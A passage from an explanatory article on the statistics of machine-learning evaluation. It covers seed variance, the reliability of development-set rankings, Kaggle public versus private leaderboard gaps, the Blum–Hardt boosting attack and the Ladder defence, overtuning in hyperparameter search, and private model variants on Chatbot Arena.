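Jordan's result did not hold for networks trained on CIFAR-10 for only four epochs. These networks had not finished learning, and some had learned more than others. The standard deviation of their test accuracy was 0.56 points, whereas independent errors would have produced 0.22. He estimated the true standard deviation at 0.52 points, and runs that did well on one half of the test images also tended to do well on the other.

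Unstable training has a similar effect. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For the larger one, the true standard deviation was about 2.1 points, ten times that of the smaller model, because some runs failed. Repeating the training and keeping the best run therefore helps with the larger model, mainly by avoiding failed runs, but would achieve almost nothing for the smaller one.

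Some properties of a model also vary much more between training runs than its accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured the share of images for which a verification program could prove that no change below a given size would alter the network's answer. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on pictures of the surface of Mars that may show frost. They checked 100 images for each network and compared its results on the first 50 with those on the last 50.

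On MNIST, the correlation between the two halves was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the size of the change, so seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the Mars pictures, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that developers cannot count on a robust seed remaining robust on new data. But the Mars figures are very imprecise, because with ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

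The contrast with MNIST is still large, and the spread of the scores explains much of it. A score based on 50 images can vary by chance with a standard deviation of at most about seven points. The MNIST networks' robustness scores had a standard deviation of 20 to 29 points, far more than chance could produce. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was mostly five or six points, not much more than the five that chance could produce on all 100 images.

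### One formula for both results

The same reasoning reconciles the seed experiments with the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. Suppose the candidates' true scores have variance t². The development set adds noise with variance s², and the test set adds independent noise of the same size. A model's two scores have only its true score in common, so their covariance is t², while each has variance t² + s². The expected correlation is therefore

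r = t² / (t² + s²).

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) uses the same ratio, known as reliability, for measurements that change with the training seed. Noise belongs in s only if it affects the candidates differently, so s excludes a drop common to all of them.

A noise level of 0.6 points is realistic for a modest development set. For tasks with two classes, Jordan showed that the variance of a run's score is about its error rate divided by twice the number of items, if the runs are calibrated as a group (when 30% of them choose a class, it is correct about 30% of the time). A model with a 7% error rate on 1,000 items would then have an s of about 0.6 points. The table applies this noise level to candidates with different spreads of true scores. The last two columns assume normal distributions and two candidates picked at random.

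| True spread t (points) | Expected correlation | Development leader also leads on test set | Development leader is truly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 91% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 76% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 56% | 65% |

With t = 10, the calculation is 100 / (100 + 0.36), or about 0.996. With t = 0.3, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2. The data sets are equally noisy in both cases, and only the candidates differ. A leaderboard that includes both weak early systems and strong recent ones resembles the first row, while a set of runs with different seeds resembles the last row or worse.

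Jordan's estimates of the true spread and the noise imply a correlation of about 0.025 between his two halves of CIFAR-10. Le and Cao give the correlation he observed as 0.031. The 30 leading systems on BIRD fall between the extremes. Zhou and colleagues found a Kendall's tau for them that, under the same assumptions, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86 and a true spread two and a half times the noise, though shared labelling errors may have inflated the tau.

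Reimers and Gurevych's correlations are lower than the formula suggests. In English named-entity recognition, a difference of about 0.42 points was just large enough to be significant, which implies a standard error of about 0.21 points. The differences between single runs had a standard deviation about twice as large, so roughly three quarters of their variance on the test set came from real differences between the runs. A development set of similar size and origin should then have given a correlation near 0.75, but the reported correlation was 0.23.

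A small development set could explain part of this shortfall on some tasks, but on TempEval the development and test sets were similar in size and the correlation was still about zero. Reimers and Gurevych took that development set from the training documents, so the test documents may have differed in ways that favoured other runs. Jordan likewise found that runs with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures differed much more on shifted data, such as sketches. Errors may also cluster within documents, in which case the bootstrap test underestimated the noise and less of the variance reflected real differences between runs.

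### Choosing between close candidates

The correlation r is also the share of a development-set lead that a developer should expect to keep on the test set. If candidates have a true spread of 0.3 points and the noise is 0.6 points, a one-point lead on the development set gives an expected lead of 0.2 points on the test set. The best of 50 such candidates would typically score 1.5 points above average on the development set, but its true performance would be only 0.3 points above average.

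A development set can therefore work well early in a project and badly later. At first, the candidates differ by several points, and the developer can reliably identify the better ones. Once the developer is comparing minor variants of a good design, t shrinks while s stays about the same. Two candidates with nearly equal scores are then best treated as tied, and cost or speed is a better reason to choose one than a lead of a few tenths of a point.

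Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the ratio of spread to noise also matters when using small language models to predict which of two training corpora will produce the better large model. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the predictions were right, while neither the spread of the models' scores nor the noise had much correlation on its own. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, reduced the noise and improved the predictions.

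A developer choosing between two methods can also reduce noise by training each one several times. Averaging K runs divides the variance due to seeds by K. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, if all the noise came from the seeds, five runs per method would raise the correlation to 0.56 and 16 runs to 0.8. Averaging does not help if the development items happen to be easier for one method, because every run is scored on the same items.

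Confirming an effect can take more runs than is practical. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve the training data. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per configuration, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. A single run per configuration was clearly not enough, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and one of them may have been an occasional failure like those of the larger BERT.

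Large effects need far fewer runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a language model five times on each version. The worst run on one version scored higher than the best run on the other. In *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026), an additional training stage improved the deployment score by 11 times the standard deviation across four seeds, and all four runs beat the version without it. The run the researchers chose by validation score ranked second of the four on validation and last in deployment, so validation helped them find a method that worked but not the best run of it.

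## Kaggle competitions: public scores against private scores

Developers usually compare models that differ by design, not just in their random seed, and they keep changing them in response to the scores. Kaggle competitions provide many examples of this process. Kaggle scores every submission on a public split and a private split, but entrants see only the public score until the competition ends.

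### A natural experiment

Kaggle releases the whole test set without labels, and entrants submit a prediction for every item. It mixes the public and private items at random, so entrants should not know which split an item belongs to.

When a competition's test set is divided at random, the public and private splits come from the same distribution. Entrants can use their public scores to tune their models to the public items, but they get no such feedback on the private ones. A systematic drop from public to private scores therefore measures how much of the public score came from this tuning. This makes the competitions a natural experiment, with the public items as the treated group and the private items as the control group. The same comparison for an established benchmark would require a new test set, which might differ from the old one in other ways.

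In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions and used a scoring rule that at least ten contests shared. Accuracy was the scoring rule in 34 contests, and 40 used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. The other 46 used average precision or a logarithmic penalty for confident errors.

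They concentrated on the accuracy contests because Kaggle publishes only total scores, not results for each item. For accuracy, the total and the number of items are enough to calculate error bars. They looked most closely at the four accuracy contests with the most submissions:

| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
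| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

Their method has one gap, because entrants have the unlabeled private items and could in principle adapt a model to those too. Roelofs and colleagues assume that this was rare and had little effect.

### All submissions and the top tenth

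*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* plots every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy for each of four contests. If overfitting were widespread, later submissions would keep improving on the public split while their private scores stalled. In all four contests, private scores rose with public ones, and a straight line fitted to the points lay close to the diagonal where the two scores are equal. The same was true of 33 of the 34 accuracy contests. The exception was a contest on detecting surfaces from robot data, whose organisers confirmed that the two splits came from different distributions.

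A plot of all submissions could hide overfitting among the best ones, which have probably had the most tuning. The analysis was therefore repeated for the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy. These submissions also stayed close to the diagonal in the voting and Cdiscount contests, but deviated from it by about one percentage point in the other two.

The top submissions in the Allstate contest did worse on the private split, as expected from overfitting, but those in the speech contest did better, which overfitting to the public items cannot explain. The speech contest had only 3,171 public items, so for accuracies between 50% and 90% the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.9 points. Chance can easily produce a one-point deviation there, but not in the Allstate contest, which had far more public items.

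### Many small p-values, small effects

The third analysis estimated how often chance would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. It took the number of mistakes a submission made on the whole test set and assumed they were divided at random between two splits of the actual sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a division produces a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance were the only cause, 5% of p-values would fall below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on.

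Only the voting contest came close to this pattern throughout. In the speech and Cdiscount contests, teams' first submissions roughly fitted it, but the full set of submissions had too many small p-values. In all four contests, the top tenth had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions and then by first submissions. Overfitting would produce this order, because teams make their first submission before they get any feedback from the public split.

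However, even a small gap can have a small p-value if the test set is large. In the Allstate contest, where the top submissions had an accuracy of about 55%, the standard error of the gap was only 0.24 points, so a one-point gap is about four standard errors, with a p-value of roughly 0.00004. If the test set had 10,000 items divided in half, the same gap would be one standard error, with a p-value of about 0.3.

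The number of small p-values is also misleading, because the calculation treats each submission as if it had its own random division of the test set, when all submissions to a contest share one. If slightly more hard items end up in the private split, most good submissions do a little worse there, so one unlucky division can produce thousands of small p-values. The researchers also suspect that many entrants used the same standard software and so made similar mistakes.

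Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this effect in Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest. They randomly split the private data in half 20 times and compared the scores of the 50 leading submissions on the two halves. In each split, most of the 50 did better on the same half, presumably because they failed on the same photographs. Such a shared shift barely affects the differences between the leading scores.

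Selection also contributes to the small p-values in the top tenth, since a submission with a lucky public score is more likely to be in that group. The contrast between first submissions and all submissions is stronger evidence of tuning to the public items, and some tuning probably did take place. Roelofs and colleagues similarly found mild overfitting in some contests, but never enough to change which submissions were among the best or how well those submissions did on private data.

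### Five outliers and a minimum size

In 29 of the 34 accuracy contests, public accuracy minus private accuracy, averaged over all submissions, was between −2 and +2 points. The averages were spread about evenly around zero, whereas widespread overfitting would have pushed most of them above zero.

The other five contests had larger drops, and each had an unusual test set:

- The robot contest had a split that was not random.
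- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
- One contest had only 90 public items.
- Two contests had only 209 and 100 private items.

With 100 private items and an accuracy of 80%, a single score has a standard error of four points. Averaging over thousands of submissions hardly reduces this error because all are scored on the same 100 items. The brain recordings come from only seven people, so they provide much less information than 4,000 independent items would, which is the same problem Miller described for questions about a shared passage. In these five contests, the gap between public and private scores was also smaller among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting would tend to make it larger. Almost all large gaps occurred in contests that teachers run for their classes, which may get less quality control than contests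 with prize money.

Based on the 32 contests with known test sizes, the paper tentatively suggests that at least 10,000 test items, public and private together, give reasonable protection against adaptive overfitting. This figure is consistent with sampling noise, since a model with 85% accuracy typically gets scores 0.7 points apart on two halves of 5,000 items. But the guideline concerns the reliability of each model's score, and it may not be enough to rank models near the top of a leaderboard, which may differ by much less than 0.7 points.

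Results were similar in the 86 contests with other scoring rules, though these had no error bars. Public and private scores agreed well in most of them, but a few had large gaps. For those few, the authors found possible explanations on Kaggle's pages, such as non-random splits or a second stage with a different test set. They conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set.

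### Splits that organisers do not draw at random

Some organisers split the data non-randomly to see how models will perform under new conditions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a history of the platform's first 15 years, describes two contests that split the data by time.

In the M5 Forecasting contest, entrants predicted 28 days of sales at Walmart. During the public period, many teams found that multiplying their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 improved their scores. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the five previous years, so the multiplier seemed sensible for the private period too. But sales did not rise as expected in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 dropped far down the ranking, while some that had not used a multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

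Competitors tuned the multipliers to the public score, but the multipliers captured a real trend and not just noise in the public data. They would have helped on both splits if the organisers had divided the same days at random. The harm came from both this tuning and a change in the data between the splits.

In the Optiver contest, entrants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks. The private scores came from market data recorded after submissions closed. Public errors fell almost to zero over the contest, but private errors fell only slightly.

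In the RNA contest described in *Ribonanza* (2024), the organisers used longer molecules for the private split than for the public one. The sequences available at the start had 115 to 206 nucleotides, while the private ones had 207 to 457. Laboratories produced and measured most of the private molecules after the contest had begun. A drop in score between the splits would be weak evidence of overfitting to the public split, because the private split tested whether models could handle longer molecules.

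Bönisch and Losaria also calculated an average gap across Kaggle's competitions. They divided each entrant's absolute change in score by the range of public scores in that contest, and the result was typically 5–10%. If public accuracies in a contest ran from 50% to 90%, this would be a change of two to four points. The figure is not comparable with the one-point deviations that Roelofs and colleagues found, which look much better. Absolute changes count chance gains as well as losses, the average includes contests with small or non-random splits, and a single failed submission can widen the range and lower the percentage.

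### Why ranks change more than scores

Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out changes in rank, which Kaggle's users call "shake-up". When many entrants have nearly the same public score, small chance differences between the splits can move them many places, which could be mistaken for overfitting. The researchers informally compared their results with an existing analysis of shake-up and found mostly the same problem contests in both.

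*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes Patel's attempt, in a 2026 contest, to train a language model on nine kinds of puzzle. Of 4,355 teams, 2,236 scored at least 0.85, but only 66 scored above 0.87. Patel's scores moved in steps of 0.004, which suggests that each split had about 250 items. About half of the teams therefore shared about five possible scores, and one more correct answer could move a team ahead of hundreds of others.

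Patel published the public and private scores of seven submissions. Each submission was an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the same language model:

| Submission | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Reference adapter | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| Version 17 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Version 18 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Experiment 138 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Unnamed, 6 June | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| Version 15 | 0.828 | 0.840 |
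| Version 6_7 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The submission with the best public score had the second-worst private score, and the one with the best private score ranked fourth by public score. Choosing by public score would have produced a selection gap of 2.8 points. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, because the best of seven private scores is likely to be lucky too.

The correlation between public and private scores is 0.91 across all seven submissions and −0.04 without version 6_7, although seven submissions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Public scores separated the one clearly weak submission from the rest but were not useful for choosing among the other six. The seed experiments and the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard differ from each other in the same way.

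The reference adapter's 2.4-point drop from the public split to the private split is too small to establish Patel's conclusion that it overfitted the public split. With 250 items per split and an accuracy of 85%, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points. Patel is right, though, that a score from a few hundred items is a poor basis for choosing between good submissions.

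Medical contests have produced more extreme reversals. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* (2018) describes a contest to predict the HPV status of patients' tumours from scans. The team that led the public leaderboard with a perfect AUC of 1.0 finished last on the private one with 0.52, barely better than guessing.

In a lung-cancer contest with 198 patients in its public test set, public scores were misleadingly high for some models and misleadingly low for others. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* (2020) reports that several entrants got perfect public scores by working out the answers from the leaderboard. Two of the ten best models on the final test set had done worse than random guessing on the public one.

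### Do small leads at the top survive?

A change of rank between the public and private splits does not show whether the leader was really better, because the private scores are noisy too. Blum and Hardt tested whether the leader was better in the photo contest, which had 200 teams, 3,600 public items and 8,400 private ones. They took the ten submissions with the best public scores and used the private data to compare the leader with each of the other nine. They used a paired t-test on the differences in score for each photograph, as Miller recommends for language models.

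Of the top ten submissions, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader after correction for the number of comparisons. The test was fair because the private data had played no part in choosing the ten.

This does not prove that the submissions were equally good, because the Bonferroni correction may have caused the tests to miss some real differences. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so at the 5% level each comparison would need a p-value below about 0.006. But even though the contest had more private items than many benchmarks have in total, its public ranking gave little indication of which leading submission was best.

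*Classifier uncertainty* (2021) notes that the top accuracies in Kaggle competitions sometimes differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so chance may decide who wins. If two models agree on 99% of items and one is truly 0.1 points better, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 78,500 test items, according to Miller's formula.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) examines eight medical contests, five on diagnosis and three on outlining structures in images. It compares the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10% with how much the difference between public and private scores varies across entrants. This variation is a suitable comparison for the lead because it excludes any drop common to all entrants. The paper reports that the variation, which is evaluation noise, is often larger than the improvement from better algorithms.

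### Resampling a leaderboard

Another way to test a lead is to bootstrap the test items, as Reimers and Gurevych did, and see how often the order changes. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) did this in *MS MARCO* for two leaderboards outside Kaggle, where systems rank passages or whole documents by how well they answer a search query. The main score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which a system scores 1 for a query if the first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

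They drew 1,000 new sets of queries at random from the originals, with repetition, and ranked the systems again on each set. The table gives the share of draws in which a system kept its official place:

| Official place | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 72.7% | 91.2% |
| 2nd | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| 3rd | 83.9% | 36.8% |
| 4th | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| 5th | 34.0% | 22.9% |

The leader on each board never fell below third place, and Craswell and colleagues conclude that the leaders did not lead by luck. Lower places were much less certain. The fifth-place system on the document leaderboard kept that place in fewer than a quarter of the draws.

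These percentages somewhat overstate the chance that the leader would also come first on a new test set, because the new set would add its own error to the error already in the observed lead. If the rest of the field is treated as a single rival, 91% falls to about 83%, and 73% to about 67%. Resampling the same queries also cannot show whether a system has overfitted them.

To check for overfitting, the organisers included 45 other queries in every submission to the document leaderboard but left them out of the public score. On these private queries, the public leader came fourth on average when they resampled the mean reciprocal rank. With more detailed relevance judgements from a separate evaluation programme, it came fifth or sixth, depending on the scoring rule, though some of its rivals may have trained on earlier judgements from that programme.

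The public leaderboard used 5,793 queries, so a difference measured on the 45 private queries has a standard error about 11 times as large. A drop from first to fourth among some forty systems is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. The leader's institution had made only two submissions, while others made as many as 12, so heavy tuning by that team is less likely. The private queries were enough to show reliably that the official baseline was worse than the leader.

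Craswell and colleagues also split the queries into random halves 100 times and compared every pair of systems on each half. With a t-test on the document task, the two halves gave the same result in about 92% of cases, both for which system was better and for whether the difference was significant. But about 80% of pairs differed significantly on at least one half, so most of the comparisons were fairly easy, and we can't infer much from the agreement rate about pairs of top-ranked systems.

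A contest on diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans had even less data, with 30 people in the public split and 28 in the private one. Varoquaux (2017) found in *Cross-validation failure* that public and private scores differed by about ±15 points. For a model with 75% accuracy, 90% of differences due to chance alone would fall within about ±19 points, so the observed differences could arise without overfitting.

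He estimates the error on a single score as half the difference between the public and private scores, or about 7.5 points. If the errors on the two splits are independent and of similar size, the difference should instead be divided by √2, which gives an error of about 11 points. In either case, one person's diagnosis changes the score by more than three points, so a lead of that size on such a leaderboard is almost no evidence that one model is better.

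### Sixty-five decisions in one entry

Final leaderboards do not show how well the public score guided an entrant's individual decisions. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, reconstructed this for his own entry in one contest. Entrants had to estimate the thickness of a muscle and the length and angle of its fibre bundles in 309 ultrasound images, 103 public and 206 private. The score is an average error, so lower is better. His entry scored 0.276 on the private split and came 69th of 690 teams, while the best private score was 0.227.

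Many of his submissions differed from an earlier one in a single respect. He could therefore compare the effect of 65 changes on the public split with the effect of the same changes on the private split:

| Size of public effect | Changes | Same direction on private split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 (57%) |

The smallest changes moved the public and private scores in the same direction little more often than expected by chance. The kind of change also mattered. Changes to how he combined his own predictions with those from other entrants' published programs moved both scores in the same direction in 19 of 21 cases. Late corrections, such as lengthening all estimates for one type of scanner by a few percent, did so in only 9 of 20, and their effects on the two scores had a correlation of 0.11.

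The late corrections in his final entry improved its public score by 0.0092 but worsened its private score by 0.0003. He had chosen them from about 20 candidates because they raised the public score, so some of those gains were bound to be luck. He had also prepared a simpler version with fewer corrections as a safeguard against overfitting, but he tuned it on the same 103 images, and it did worse than the final entry.

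Kooklan warns that the threshold of 0.01 applies only to his entry and this scoring rule. Even there, public score changes of about that size did not reliably predict private ones. He kept an older model because two newer ones scored worse in public by about 0.014 and 0.009, but their angle estimates would have improved his private score by 0.012 and 0.005. He puts the typical error in a late correction's public effect at 0.005 to 0.008, so the threshold is only about one to two standard errors. The 65 comparisons are also not independent, because they share 13 starting points and the same images.

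### How large a public lead has to be

Public scores predict private scores better when the splits are larger. The following table is for a hypothetical contest with two random splits of equal size, models with 85% accuracy, and two leading models that agree on 95% of items. The last column gives the public lead at which the leading model is 95% likely to lead on the private split too. All changes and leads are in percentage points.

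| Items in each split | Typical change in a score | Typical change in a lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Kaggle results support using public scores to estimate private ones when the split is random and the public part has thousands of items. Tuning by thousands of entrants usually widened the gap between the two scores by a point or less. With a few hundred items, a public score is still enough to tell a failed model from a good one, but it can be several points away from the private score even without tuning.

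Broad rankings carry over from the public leaderboard to the private one, so a submission in the public top tenth of a large contest will probably also do well on the private one. A submission's exact rank is reliable only if few rivals' scores differ from its own by less than the lead in the last column. In Patel's contest, which had about 250 items per split, that lead is more than 0.02, and about half the entrants scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

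For a lead between two particular models, the last column is a lower limit because it assumes that the lead is not a result of selection. A developer who has kept the best of 20 variants needs a larger lead. The column also assumes a random split between public and private items. The M5 split was not random, so the teams could not have learned from any number of public items that sales would not rise in June.

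## Tuning many times against the same evaluation set

Keeping the best of 20 variants inflates the winner's score, but using reported scores to construct new submissions can inflate it much more. Blum and Hardt described an attack in which a competitor with no model and no access to the labels climbs a public leaderboard using only the scores of earlier submissions. Ordinary tuning usually inflates scores far less, though the usual explanations for this depend on assumptions that do not always hold.

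### The best of k candidates

Suppose k candidates are equally good, and each score has an independent, roughly normal error with standard deviation s. The chance that a given score is more than x standard deviations too high falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Among k candidates, about one should reach the level at which k × e^(−x²/2) = 1. Solving for x, the winning score is too high by about

s × √(2 ln k).

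This formula somewhat overestimates the average unless k is enormous, so the table also shows the exact average. The last column applies the exact average to 1,000 test items and models with 80% accuracy, for which s is 1.26 points.

| Candidates | √(2 ln k) | Exact multiple of s | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
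| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Trying a thousand times as many candidates multiplies the inflation by only 2.5. The developer loses nothing by picking the winner, because the candidates are equally good, so there is a validation-test gap but no selection gap. The inflation becomes a problem when someone compares the winner's score with that of a rival model whose developer tried only one candidate.

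### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt showed how to use all k scores, whereas picking the best candidate uses only one. For example, a contest might have 4,000 public items, half labelled 0 and half labelled 1, and a competitor who knows nothing about them.

1. The competitor submits 400 vectors of random labels. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.79 points.
2. Whenever a vector scores below 50%, the competitor flips all its labels, so that 49.2% becomes 50.8%. All 400 vectors now score at least 50%, with an average of 50.63%.
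3. For each item, the competitor takes the majority vote of the 400 vectors and submits the result.

On a typical item, 202.5 of the vectors now have the right label and 197.5 have the wrong one. The number of right votes varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time, and the final submission scores about 60% on the public items. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the scores depended only on the labels of the public items, and the majority vote on any other item is a random guess.

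Submitting the best single vector would have given only about 52%. Reaching 60% by picking the best random vector would take around 10^36 of them. For k submissions and n items, the attack gains about √(k/n)/π as long as k is well below n, so four times as many submissions double the gain. (Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring vectors instead of flipping them, which gives about 57% here.)

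Rounding the scores gives little protection. The proof still works if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 points in this example. Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places at the time, which introduces a much smaller error. The competitor also does not need to know which items are public.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Nearly all of the 400 random vectors would then get the same reported score, so the competitor could not tell which ones to flip.

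They define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported best score and the true score of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, and with high probability, the Ladder keeps this error to the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

whatever strategy the competitor uses. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the distance with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

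The proof is based on counting what a competitor could learn. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.05 a team can improve at most about 20 times. The team's only feedback is when those improvements occur and how large they are. This limits how many different submissions any strategy could lead to, so with a large test set, the score is unlikely to be much too high for any of them. A wider margin gives the team less information but makes the reported score coarser.

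The Ladder's guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 400 submissions, the inequality guarantees only that the error is below about 21 points with 95% probability, and that bound is twice the error the boosting attack produces. But the bound barely grows with further submissions, and in simulation the Ladder's error was much smaller than the bound. Even under an attack adapted to the Ladder, the error was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of k random vectors.

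For real contests, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed margin with one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. They reran all 1,785 valid submissions to Kaggle's photo contest under this rule, and only a few places among the top ten changed. Because that contest had little overfitting, the rerun is evidence that the Ladder preserves an already accurate ranking, but it doesn't show that the Ladder can correct a ranking distorted by overfitting. The margin is also lenient, since a submission no better than the previous best would pass it about 16% of the time.

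### An attack on small samples

In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found a method that outperforms the Ladder when data are scarce, as they often are in medical contests. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each and split them about equally into training, public and final sets. They then shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could predict them.

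The attacker submits 1,000 models, each based on one measurement, and notes which model last improved the reported score. That model's measurement must fit the public outcomes unusually well by chance. The attacker keeps it, submits 999 models that each add one other measurement, and repeats the process. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the public error had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on the final set stayed close to 1, the error of a useless model.

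This does not contradict the Ladder's guarantee. With about 40 public cases and 10,000 submissions, any score would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover squared error, which has no upper limit.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise by reporting the average score over a few random resamples of the public cases instead of the exact score. With ten resamples, the attacker had trouble seeing where the score had improved. With 100 or 1,000, the noise averaged out and the improvement was visible again. LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in every setting they tried, but an attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the scores. They therefore recommend rejecting duplicates and keeping some limit on submissions. As an illustration, they suggest that an organiser who would otherwise allow three submissions might allow 30 with the Ladder or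 300 with LadderBoot.

### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

Most developers use a validation set for ordinary tuning rather than an attack. For example, a program tries hundreds of hyperparameter configurations (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training) and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often such a search later replaces a good configuration with a worse one.

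At each point in the search, the favourite is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the favourite's test error minus the lowest test error of any favourite up to that point. It is never larger than the selection gap, because the selection gap also includes good configurations that were never the favourite. Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest reduction in test error that tuning had achieved over the first configuration. If the favourite's test error falls from 20% to 15% during the search and ends at 16%, relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. A value above 1, which Schneider and colleagues call severe, means that the final model is worse than the first.

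They calculated this for runs from seven published collections of tuning experiments. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, 70% had less than 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and had severe overtuning in more than 15%.

These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable when the gain is close to zero. With so small a gain, a little overtuning is enough to push the test score below its starting point, so 10% may well be too low for tuning in general.

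For a closer look, they used 14,400 runs from one collection, each a random search over 500 configurations on a task with two classes. They fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each feature of the setup. The table gives its estimates for runs scored by accuracy, in percentage points:

| Setup | Validation-test gap | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net, 500 examples, one split | 3.0 | 1.1 |
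| CatBoost, 500 examples, one split | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Elastic Net, 500 examples, repeated cross-validation | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Elastic Net, 5,000 examples, one split | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Elastic Net is a simple linear method, and CatBoost builds its predictions from many decision trees. With 500 examples, a single split leaves only 100 for validation, while repeated cross-validation uses every example for validation five times. The estimates are rough because the model adds up separate effects and ignores interactions between them.

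Flexible learners were more prone to overtuning here. The odds of any overtuning were five times as high for CatBoost as for Elastic Net, and more than three times as high for a neural network. But learners are hard to rank in general, because in two of the other collections, methods based on decision trees were among the most robust and neural networks did worse. A small validation set is a more consistent warning sign of overtuning.

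Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off well before 500 configurations. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, overtuned slightly more often than random search but less severely. Stopping early helped only a little. Schneider and colleagues also cite earlier work in which setting aside extra data for the final choice made results worse, because it left less data for the search. Repeated cross-validation was the most reliable remedy, but it required training each configuration 25 times.

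### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their direct comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

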